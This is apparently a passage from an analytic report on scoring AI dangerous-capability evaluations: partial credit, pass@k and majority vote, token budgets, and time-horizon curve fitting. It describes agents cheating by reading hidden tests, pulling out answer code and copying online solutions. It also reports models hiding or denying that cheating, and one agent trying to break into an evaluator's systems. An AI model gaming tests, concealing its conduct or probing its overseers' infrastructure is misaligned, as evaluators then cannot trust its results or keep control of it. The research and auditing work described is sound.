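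A more skilled person may be able to repair the protocol, but how easily depends on the type of mistake, which a plain percentage doesn't record. They can often notice a missing step and look it up or ask again, but a wrong temperature stated confidently looks the same as a right one. *Toward a valid instrument for measuring physics quantitative literacy* (2020) describes a physics test whose scale separates answers that are correct but incomplete from answers that mix correct and incorrect choices. I expect a correct but incomplete answer to be more useful to an attacker, even where both kinds earn the same partial credit.

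The other argument for partial credit is that it gives earlier warning. When a task needs ten correct parts, a model can improve from 50% to 70% on each part while its all-or-nothing score rises only from 0.1% to 3%. Improving to 95% on each part then raises the score to 60%. An evaluator who tracked only complete successes would see almost no change for a long time and then a sudden jump. AISI's network attack task followed this pattern. No model completed the attack before Mythos Preview, but Opus 4.6 had already got halfway through the steps.

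Partial credit can also capture help that would be missed by a rule that scores every refusal as zero. When SecureBio gave a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 a task on evading the screening of DNA orders, the model partly or completely refused 23% of the time but typically still submitted a partly correct answer.

A rubric can combine all-or-nothing scoring with partial credit. SecureBio grades its World-Class Bio test, which covers very specialised knowledge, against lists of things an answer must and must not include. An evaluator could give partial credit for items on the first list and a zero to any answer that includes something on the second. An answer with eight of ten required points would then score 80%, or zero if it also contained a fatal error. This only works if the experts who write the rubric can tell which errors are fatal for which users.

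When a threshold concerns models acting alone, complete success seems the right basis for the verdict, and evaluators can treat partial scores as a warning that the threshold may be close. The combined rule is a better fit for thresholds about helping people, because it allows for repairable gaps without giving credit for instructions that would fail. Evaluators who record the mark for every part can apply both rules to the same outputs with almost no extra work.

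## Combining repeated attempts

Evaluators who run each task several times need a rule for turning something like one success in five into a result.

The mean success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Evaluators also call it pass@1, because it estimates the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Best-of-k is the equivalent for tasks with a continuous score, where the evaluator keeps the highest of *k* scores. Under majority vote, a task counts as solved only if more than half of the attempts succeed.

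Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt, independently of the others. The chance that five attempts all fail is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so pass@5 is 67%. A majority needs three, four or five successes, and the probability of that is:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 6%

| One attempt | At least one success in five | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 67% | 6% |
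| 60% | 99% | 68% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 99% |

With a cut-off of 50%, the model with a 20% chance of success per attempt scores above the cut-off under pass@5 and far below it under the other two rules.

### Who can check the result and retry

Pass@k fits an attacker who can recognise a success and can try again after a failure. For example, someone who uses a model to break into a server soon finds out whether the attack worked. Best-of-k fits an attacker who can rank the model's outputs, for instance by timing several versions of a program.

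A beginner with five different protocols for growing a virus usually can't tell which one is sound, and testing each could take weeks in a laboratory. The mean score across attempts is a better guide to how much help that person gets. The beginner could also ask the same question many times and trust the most common answer. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, distinguish this from requiring more than half of the answers to be right. A right answer that comes up only 20% of the time is still the most common if no single wrong answer comes up as often. Choosing the most common answer could work for a temperature or a dose, but hardly for a page of instructions, which will differ in some detail every time.

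Retrying is also risky if someone is watching. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports pass@1 over three attempts on CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on real web applications. OpenAI uses this measure because consistency affects the cost of finding flaws and the chance of evading systems that look for large numbers of attempts. In Apollo Research's sabotage tests, reported in the same card, GPT-5.4 had a mean score of 0.56 and a best-of-10 score of 0.74. The mean seems the better guide if one clumsy attempt would expose the model, and the best-of-10 score if nobody would notice.

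Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that a model that needs many attempts to succeed at a network attack may not directly help a novice who relies on it to do everything, but that an expert could still benefit from its exploration.

When an evaluation tests a safeguard, the attacker's retries count against the model. In the jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model facing *n* attacks passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If a model has a 99% chance of resisting each attack, and the attacks are independent, it would resist all 100 out of 100 only 37% of the time.

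### Estimating pass@k

The standard estimator comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). If *c* of *n* attempts succeeded, then:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. For example, Mythos Preview finished AISI's 32-step network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. The mean success rate is 30%, and a majority vote over the ten attempts counts the task as unsolved.

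Putting the observed success rate, 0.3, into 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ* instead gives 83%. This shortcut gives too low a figure on average, and some of the error remains even when *n* is more than five times *k*. A model can therefore appear to improve just because the evaluator ran more attempts.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on code-writing agents that shares its title with Dragoi and colleagues' work, lists two requirements for the estimator: the attempts must be independent, and *n* must be reasonably large compared with *k*. It also warns against treating the test cases for one submitted program as separate attempts. OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 on each of its professional-level hacking challenges 16 times and reported pass@12. Under the standard formula, a challenge scores zero with no successes in 16 attempts, 75% with one, and 95% with two. OpenAI describes the figure as pass@12 "over the best set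 of rollouts" (attempts). If that means picking the best 12 of the 16, a challenge with a single success would score 100%.

OpenAI goes further in its Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks, where a model passes a scenario if it completes it at least once in 16 attempts. A model with a 5% chance per attempt would pass such a scenario 56% of the time. Luck could easily explain why GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios and GPT-5.4 passed 11, and why the older GPT-5.2-Codex passed one that both of them failed.

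### Why the average success rate is not enough

Evaluators sometimes publish only an average over all tasks, and readers can't convert it into pass@k. Suppose a test has ten tasks. One model has a 20% chance of solving each task on any attempt, while another always solves two tasks and never solves the other eight, so both average 20%. The first model's pass@5 is 67% and the second's is 20%, but on a majority vote over five attempts, the first scores 6% and the second 20%.

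As *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) sets out, pass@k for a whole test is the average of a separate curve for each of its *T* tasks:

pass@k = (1/*T*) × Σ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)*ᵏ*]

Putting the average success rate into the formula for a single task gives the right answer only if every task is equally hard for the model. Otherwise the answer is too high, sometimes by a lot. SRE-Bench asks models to work out what a program does without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the challenges on the first attempt, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release. If all the challenges had been equally hard, its pass@4 would have been about 96%, but OpenAI reported 68.7%. Sol kept failing most of the challenges that it failed on the first attempt.

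METR, which runs each software task six times, found something similar. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its success rate on the mixed tasks was 50%, its average was also 50%, but its pass@6 was only about 66%, not the 98% expected if every task had a 50% success rate. Six failures also don't prove that a model can't solve a task, since a model with a 5% chance per attempt would fail all six 74% of the time.

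### What developers and institutes reported

| Evaluator and model | Test | Attempts per task | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | Long virology tasks | 5 | Best-of-5 or pass@5 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | Hacking challenges | 30 | Pass@30 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | Hard software repairs | 10 | Mean |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 | Hacking challenges | 16 | Pass@12 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 | Web application attacks | 3 | Mean |
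| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 | Simulated networks | 16 | At least one success |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | SRE-Bench | 4 | Pass@1 and pass@4 |
| AISI, Mythos Preview | Hacking challenges | 5 | Mean |
| AISI, Mythos Preview | Simulated networks | 10 | Mean steps and number of full completions |

The clearest example of two rules for combining attempts giving different verdicts is in Anthropic's autonomy tests for Opus 4.5. One task was to build software around a much weaker model to improve its score on a text-based reinforcement learning problem. The cut-off was a score above 0.9, which Anthropic estimated to represent eight hours of human work. The best attempt scored 0.975, while the mean was below 0.9. Anthropic counted the cut-off as crossed, but it would not have been crossed if the mean had been used.

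That flip did not decide the overall verdict. The test suite was meant to help rule out the possibility that the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On another task in the suite, speeding up machine-learning code, the best score and the mean score both passed the cut-off. Anthropic concluded that the suite could no longer help rule out that capability, and relied partly on a survey of 18 staff, none of whom thought the model had reached the threshold.

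The software repair test had a more precise cut-off, which was an average pass rate above 50% on 45 problems over ten trials. Opus 4.5 solved 21, or 47%. If the test had counted every problem the model solved at least once in ten trials, it might well have gained the two extra problems needed to exceed the cut-off.

On the virology tasks, Anthropic treats a score below 50% as ruling the capability out and a score above 80% as a sign that it is present. Opus 4.5 scored 84.5% on one task as the best of five attempts, and 91.2% on the other as pass@5. If scores on the first task varied between attempts with a standard deviation of five points, the best of five would usually be about six points above the mean. The mean would then be about 79%, which falls between the two thresholds and calls for more testing. A best-of-five score below 50% would be strong evidence that the capability is absent,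 but one just above 80% is weaker evidence that a beginner would get reliable help. Anthropic was still using these tasks for Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026.

ExploitBench, which OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, has a more generous scoring rule than best-of-k. It tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into attacks, and lists 16 capabilities for each flaw. The score counts every capability the model shows in any of five attempts, and full control of the program in any attempt earns full marks. If one attempt shows six capabilities and another shows four of those plus two new ones, the pooled score is eight out of 16, although no single attempt showed more than six. Astra scored 100%, so pooling could no longer decide whether it succeeded on any flaw, but pooling could still raise a weaker model's score.

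On CyScenarioBench, a set of long cyber tasks from Irregular, the average success rate and the number of tasks solved can differ widely. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 11% of attempts on average but solved 5 of the 11 tasks (45%) at least once. With any cut-off between 11% and 45%, the verdict would depend on which figure was used. On a ten-task version, GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% and solved nine tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27% and solved six. Astra's lead looks larger on the average, which counts repeated successes on the same task.

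The rule for combining attempts doesn't affect the score when a model succeeds every time. Opus 4.5 averaged 82% on Cybench's hacking tasks, but the later Mythos Preview scored 100% at pass@1 on the 35 tasks it attempted, according to *Section 3* of an unofficial summary of Anthropic's Mythos Preview card. The autonomy results in *Section 2* still use the best speed-up for one coding task and the average speed-up for another.

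### Token and time limits

The number of attempts is hard to interpret without the token limit for each one. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests with Irregular in which recent models made good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which could take it past a capability threshold.

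An evaluator could use the same 50 million tokens for 25 short attempts. If the model had an independent 5% chance of solving each task on each attempt, it would solve 72% of the tasks at least once, more than in the single long run. But if the model always solved 5% of the tasks and never solved the others, 25 attempts would still solve only 5%. Some tasks need a long run. When AISI limited GPT-5.5 to 2.5 million tokens per task, the model solved five of the six longest tasks every time, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. AISI keeps the low limit so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do.

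OpenAI showed this trade-off on SRE-Bench by adding up the tokens from all four attempts. At pass@4, GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges with about a quarter of the tokens that GPT-5.6 Sol used. Four attempts by Astra therefore used about as many tokens as one by Sol, so for an attacker with a fixed budget, it is fairer to compare Astra's 99.2% with Sol's first-attempt score of 55.9%.

Irregular suggests reporting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI's runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 each on average. At that price, a task the model solves once in 20 attempts costs about $200 per success. A 5% success rate is therefore not very reassuring if an attacker can afford that amount and can check the results.

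### Does pass@k reward guessing?

With enough attempts, any model with some chance of answering correctly will do so. On a multiple-choice question with four options, guessing gives a pass@5 of 76% and a pass@10 of 94%. Requiring the model to correctly mark each of five statements true or false reduces the problem, but random marking would still give a pass@5 of about 15%.

Dragoi and colleagues show the same effect on a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. An open model that had not been trained on these problems reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 attempts, which they argue reflects chance more than reasoning. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping *k* between 2 and 32 for this reason, but 32 is far too many for a question with four options.

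Dragoi and colleagues propose a different measure, Cover@τ, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. On a harder set of mathematics problems, two training methods produced models with almost the same mean success rate, 17.9% and 18.0%. The first model solved more problems in at least 20% of attempts (22.7% against 20.3%), while the second solved more in at least 80% of attempts (15.4% against 12.0%). Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, and a larger *k* puts more weight on rare successes. For pass@30, half the weight falls on success rates below about 2.3%.

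For hacking tasks, that emphasis on rare successes is much easier to defend. If a flag contains 16 random letters and digits, there are about 8 × 10²⁴ possibilities, so 30 blind guesses have essentially no chance. A model that submits the right flag once in 30 attempts has almost certainly found it somehow, and an attacker who can run the model 30 times could do the same. This reasoning doesn't apply to multiple-choice questions, because a real attacker, unlike the evaluator, has no answer key to check which guess was right.

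## What counts as success in agent tasks

A correct flag shows that an agent obtained the secret string, but not how. The agent may have broken into the target system, as the evaluator intended, or copied the string from a solution posted online.

Most agent tasks end in an automatic check of this kind. For software tasks, it is usually a set of unit tests, short programs that run the agent's code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the right ones. Unit tests are cheap and fast, but they only check what their writers thought of checking. An agent can therefore pass with work that a person would reject. It can also pass by cheating, which means exploiting the test environment or breaking the task's rules. (Many researchers call this reward hacking.)

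Unit tests also sometimes fail valid solutions. OpenAI says that tests taken from open-source projects can be too strict, because the developers wrote them to check one specific change rather than to accept every valid solution.

### Passing the tests and passing review

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares unit tests with human review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them in a simple agent set-up without seeing the unit tests, which the developers had written for their own solutions.

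The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its runs, with a 95% interval from 19% to 57%. METR then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and found that none could be merged into the project without further changes.

| Problem | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
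| Formatting and similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the original developer had spent on the whole task. The sample was only four submissions, and both projects have unusually high standards for documentation and testing.

A larger study by METR (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses unit tests to automatically score solutions to 500 real problems from open-source software. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 patches (proposed changes to the code) by five AI models. The patches covered 95 tasks from three projects. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They did not know whether a person or a model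 had written each patch.

On second review, reviewers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. On the unit tests, the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 30 of the 95 tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 51, Claude 4 Opus 60, GPT-5 61 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 63.

| Standard | Average of the five models |
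|---|---|
| Passes the unit tests | 56% |
| Maintainers would accept it, adjusted | about 32% |
| Maintainers would accept it, unadjusted | about 21% |

The average model scores above a 50% cut-off on the unit tests but well below it on the maintainers' verdicts. Relaxing the maintainers' standard made little difference. When a patch only had to be more than 80% of the way to an acceptable one, adjusted scores were still about half the unit-test scores.

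The adjusted gap of 24 points doesn't show that the models couldn't do better. Each had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after comments, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study dates from 2025. OpenAI has since stopped using the benchmark because it is increasingly contaminated (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). But newer models can still fall short of a human standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models on real work tasks at the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that top its index of AI capabilities.

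For many dangerous capability evaluations, the maintainers' standard is too demanding. Someone who wants a working attack does not care whether the code has documentation, and would be willing to spend 26 minutes tidying it up. They would care about a fault in the core function, which one of the four submissions that passed the tests in the 2025 study had. Code quality matters more when the threshold concerns a model that does research unattended for weeks, since the model would have to build on its own earlier work. If reviewers record functional faults separately from faults of style, an evaluator can apply either standard to the same reviews.

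### What evaluators mean by cheating

The US standards agency NIST judges cheating by what the evaluator intended, regardless of whether the model understood that it was doing something wrong. An unintended solution makes the score misleading either way. It also makes comparisons between models unfair, because it puts those that keep to the spirit of the instructions at a disadvantage.

In its own evaluations, NIST found two types of cheating by agents. In solution contamination, the agent gets information it would not have in the real situation, such as a published answer. In grader gaming, it passes the automatic check without doing the task, for instance by writing code that handles only the cases in the unit tests.

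Under NIST's definition, an agent can cheat without breaking a stated rule. For example, if an evaluator gives an agent a web search tool and sets no rules for its use, the agent still cheats if it looks up a published solution.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

In June 2026, METR used its suite of software tasks to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model is expected to complete half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard agent set-up. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about tests it was not supposed to see. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

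The time horizon depended almost entirely on how the evaluators scored those runs.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If a developer had set the cut-off at one 40-hour working week, Sol would have been below it under the first treatment and above it under the other two. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

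METR normally counts cheating as failure. Dropping the runs may look more neutral, but it does something odd to the data. In this invented example, a model makes six attempts at each of three tasks:

| Task | What happened | Cheating fails | Runs dropped | Cheating succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 5 honest successes, 1 honest failure | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 12 hours | 2 honest successes, 4 cheated runs | 2 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 6 of 6 |
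| 30 hours | 6 cheated runs | 0 of 6 | no data | 6 of 6 |

Dropping the cheated runs changes the result on the 12-hour task from poor to perfect, based on two attempts, and removes the 30-hour task altogether. The 2-hour task remains, but it provides little evidence about the model's limit because the model nearly always succeeds at that length. With no evidence from longer tasks, almost any horizon above 12 hours would fit the remaining data. Dropping the cheated runs for Sol also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

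Dropping runs in which the model cheated can also bias the estimated success rate, just as dropping unreadable answers does on a multiple-choice test. If a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, most of the dropped runs would otherwise have been failures, so the estimate comes out too high.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Each depends on which runs the evaluators identified as cheating and on a guess about what Sol would have done if it had not cheated. The tasks were also too short for such a capable model. METR had warned in May 2026 that its suite gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours, and two of the three estimates and much of the interval around the third fall in that range.

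METR judged that Sol had not reached the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, and that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development. METR based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks.

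This argument is reasonable, but weaker than a good measurement would have been. Appealing to the trend is least useful in the case that matters most, when a model has jumped ahead of it. Cheating can also go unnoticed in benchmark scores unless someone reads the transcripts. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published statement, although METR says it did not change its conclusions because of their review.

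Later results support the judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, on newer and harder tasks. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ. But a horizon of 270 hours would have put Sol ten times ahead of models released months later, which makes the estimate of 11.3 hours much easier to believe.

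GPT-5.4 seems to have been a smaller case of the same problem. According to Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, its time horizon was about 5.7 hours if cheating counted as failure and about 13 hours if it counted as success. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, so the scoring choice would decide which model had the longer one. These figures need some caution because the article is labelled "AI-generated", takes the numbers from an unnamed observer, and wrongly describes a time horizon as the length of time a model can work on its own. On its own page, METR confirms only that it added GPT-5.4 to its public results on 10 April 2026.

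### Finding the cheating

Evaluators can re-score a run only if they notice the cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual reading to flag suspicious runs. Several people then check the flagged runs and decide how to score them.

The security company Dreadnode used a more elaborate process for hacking tasks. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, describe four stages:

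1. An AI judge read the whole transcript of each run and looked for cheating.
2. A program searched the same transcript for suspicious patterns, such as web searches that named the competition a task came from.
3. The AI judge looked again at anything that only the program had flagged.
4. A person settled the remaining disagreements and spot-checked the less certain verdicts.

The researchers added the program because the AI judge worked well on short transcripts but missed signs of cheating in those with more than 100 messages. But the program flagged legitimate attacks on the target as cheating, because some use the same commands.

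Missed cheating inflates an agent's score, while wrongly flagging honest passes lowers it. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, 20 of them by cheating. A process that catches 80% of the cheating and wrongly flags 5% of the honest passes would remove 16 cheated passes and 2 honest ones, leaving a score of 42% when the correct score is 40%. Missed cheating probably distorts time horizons more than simple averages, because long tasks have the most influence on a capable model's horizon and tend to produce long transcripts, where the AI judge missed the most cheating.

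AISI reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Reading their written reasoning was not enough either, since models often cheated without mentioning it there, and sometimes considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

AISI instead uses an AI monitor that reviews both reasoning and actions. Its staff tested the monitor on known examples of cheating to estimate how much it misses, and they treat the resulting rates as lower bounds. They also review transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation the institute publishes, and they know of no successful cheating in those results.

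### How often models cheat

NIST searched its old evaluation logs in 2025 and found that successful cheating was rare. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed five by satisfying the unit tests without properly fixing the problem, which raised its score by one percentage point. NIST also found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench hacking task with the help of an online solution, and one in which o3 did. Attempts were much more common, and all 14 models tried to guess a flag on at least one Cybench task, but no guess was right.

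Kouremetis and colleagues got a very different result on the same benchmark. They tested 22 models from seven companies on 23 Cybench tasks of medium difficulty. The models had web search tools and were not told to avoid cheating. On average, they passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without any sign of cheating. GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks, two of them without any sign of cheating.

Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier audits partly to a broader definition of cheating and partly to the missing instruction. Newer models may also be better at finding shortcuts. Under the broader definition, a run with any cheating attempt does not count as clean, even if the attempt failed and the agent then found the flag legitimately. Some of the 15-point gap may therefore come from runs that the agent solved legitimately.

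Cheating rates also differ widely between models. Gray Swan, the security company behind the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched a public record of cheating in December 2026, based on 20 models and 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

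An evaluator can't use those rates to correct a capability score, because the scenarios are ordinary tasks and the definition covers harm that may not raise any score. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. A model's rate also depends on its surroundings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

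A low rate of detected misbehaviour helps measurement because fewer results need re-scoring, but only if the detection works. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see. It worries more about a future model that appears to behave well because it has learned to avoid detection.

### Is successful cheating evidence of capability?

One view is that evaluators discard evidence of danger when they mark a run as a failure for breaking the task's rules, since real attackers have no rules to follow. On CVE-Bench, where an agent has to attack a web application through a particular known flaw, NIST found that several models had produced the required effect on the server by some other route. An attacker whose aim was to put the server out of action would still have succeeded. Some cheating also takes real skill, and an agent that can break into the system that grades it may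 well be able to break into others.

Many shortcuts exist only because the task is a test. An agent can look up published solutions to past hacking competitions, for example, but a company's private network has no published solution. Shortcuts also make the difficulty rating wrong. If an agent takes the answer to a 20-hour task from a file left within reach, it has shown that it can find a file, which might take a person ten minutes. A time horizon can reach 270 hours when evaluators count such runs as successes on 20-hour tasks.

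Marking the run as a failure is not obviously right either, because it assumes that the model could not have done the work without cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues in effect tested this assumption by running the same tasks with two other prompts. The standard prompt told the agent to solve the task legitimately and not to look for the answer. The severe prompt listed prohibited actions and threatened automatic failure.

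| Model | No instruction | Standard prompt | Severe prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 passes, 8 clean | 20 passes, 20 clean | 14 passes, 14 clean |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 passes, 2 clean | 11 passes, 9 clean | 8 passes, 7 clean |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 passes, 3 clean | 11 passes, 10 clean | 10 passes, 10 clean |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 passes, 2 clean | 4 passes, 2 clean | 2 passes, 2 clean |

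With no instruction about cheating, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 8 of the 23 tasks cleanly (35%) and attempted to cheat on the other 15, so its true ability could have been anywhere from 8 tasks to all 23. When told not to cheat, it solved 20 cleanly (87%). If the cut-off were 50%, counting its cheating without the instruction as failure would have missed the capability, while counting it as success would have given the right verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, solved only two tasks cleanly in each condition, even though its rate of attempted cheating fell from 52% with no instruction to 35% with the standard prompt and 26% with the severe one.

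Across all the models, the clean rate rose from 26% with no instruction to about 36% with the standard prompt and 34% with the severe one. Counting cheating as failure, as is usual, therefore understated what these models could do by eight to ten points. Each model had one run per task under each prompt, so differences of a task or two mean little. The drop from 20 to 14 for Claude Opus 4.8 is larger, and the severe prompt may have led it to avoid some legitimate actions.

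So a cheated run is best treated as one that did not measure what the evaluator wanted. The remedy is to close the loophole, tell the model the rules and run the task again. Instructions alone don't prevent all cheating, since eight of the 22 models still passed at least one task by cheating under the severe prompt. If there is no time to rerun the task, the evaluator can count cheated runs first as passes and then as failures, and see whether the verdict changes. For Sol, the two scores were too far apart for this to help.

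The exception is a shortcut that a real attacker could also use. The unplanned route on CVE-Bench may deserve credit as an attack, but only if a real server would be equally exposed, and the credit should match the difficulty of the route the agent took.

Cheating can also matter for a threshold other than the one being tested. AISI once misconfigured a hacking task so that it was impossible to solve. The model tried to get into the institute's evaluation systems by writing and running code on an outside service on the open internet, and set off a security alert. The attempt failed and did no damage. The run scores zero on the task, but anyone assessing whether the model might escape human control would want to know about it.

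## Calculating a time horizon from task results

METR has to fit a curve to the task results to calculate a time horizon. For the strongest models, the details of the fit can change the horizon by several hours, even when everyone agrees how to score cheated runs such as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### From runs to a curve

METR's suite has 228 tasks that take humans from about a second to more than 20 hours. Five come from RE-Bench, 157 from HCAST and 66 from SWAA, a set of very short tasks.

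The calculation needs a human completion time for each task. METR usually pays skilled contractors to do the task as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If three people need one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4), whereas an ordinary average would be 2 hours 20 minutes. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations, METR estimates that ordinary averages would make the times about 25% longer. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical re-analysis of METR's data, reports that 29% of the tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. METR thinks the human times are probably too long for professionals doing similar work in their own jobs, because the contractors start with much less background on each task.

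The model attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. Many tasks are variants of one another, so METR groups the tasks into 79 families and gives each task a weight of 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of tasks in its family. In a family of 16, each task has a weight of one quarter, so the whole family counts four times as much as a task with no variants, instead of 16 times. In a March 2026 note on modelling choices, METR found that removing the weights changed horizons by less than 10%, as did leaving out SWAA.

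METR then assumes that the model's chance of success falls along an S-shaped (logistic) curve as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the task's human time, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is 50% whatever the slope. A program searches for the values of *h* and *β* that make the model's actual results most probable, taking the weights into account.

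The horizon for any other success rate *p* comes from rearranging the same equation:

*p*-horizon = *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

For an 80% horizon, 1/*p* − 1 is 0.25. If *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 0.6, the 80% horizon is 12 × 0.25^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours. If *β* is 1, the horizon is 12 × 0.25, or 3 hours.

| Human time | Chance of success, *β* = 0.6 | Chance of success, *β* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.9% |
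| 15 minutes | 91% | 98% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 92% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 29% |

Both curves have a 50% horizon of 12 hours, but on one-hour tasks the model with the shallower curve would fail more than twice as often. That curve is close to the one METR fitted to Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, roughly a tenth as long. For the models in METR's original 2025 work, Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

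Horizons at higher success rates depend even more on the slope. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds if *β* is 0.6 and about seven minutes if *β* is 1. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, partly because a few broken tasks or a different method could change it so much.

### When better results lower the horizon

In its March note, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's time horizon after changing the model's record to count every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though no result got worse.

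This happens because the fit is very sensitive to surprising failures. If the curve gives an attempt a chance *p* of success and the attempt fails, the fit adds a penalty of −ln(1 − *p*). The penalty is about 0.7 for a failure at *p* = 50% and about 6.9, ten times as much, for a failure at *p* = 99.9%. Strong models occasionally fail tasks that take a person a minute or two. A shallow curve reduces the penalty for those failures because it gives short tasks a lower chance of success. But the same slope applies to long tasks, so a shallow curve falls to 50% only at a longer task length.

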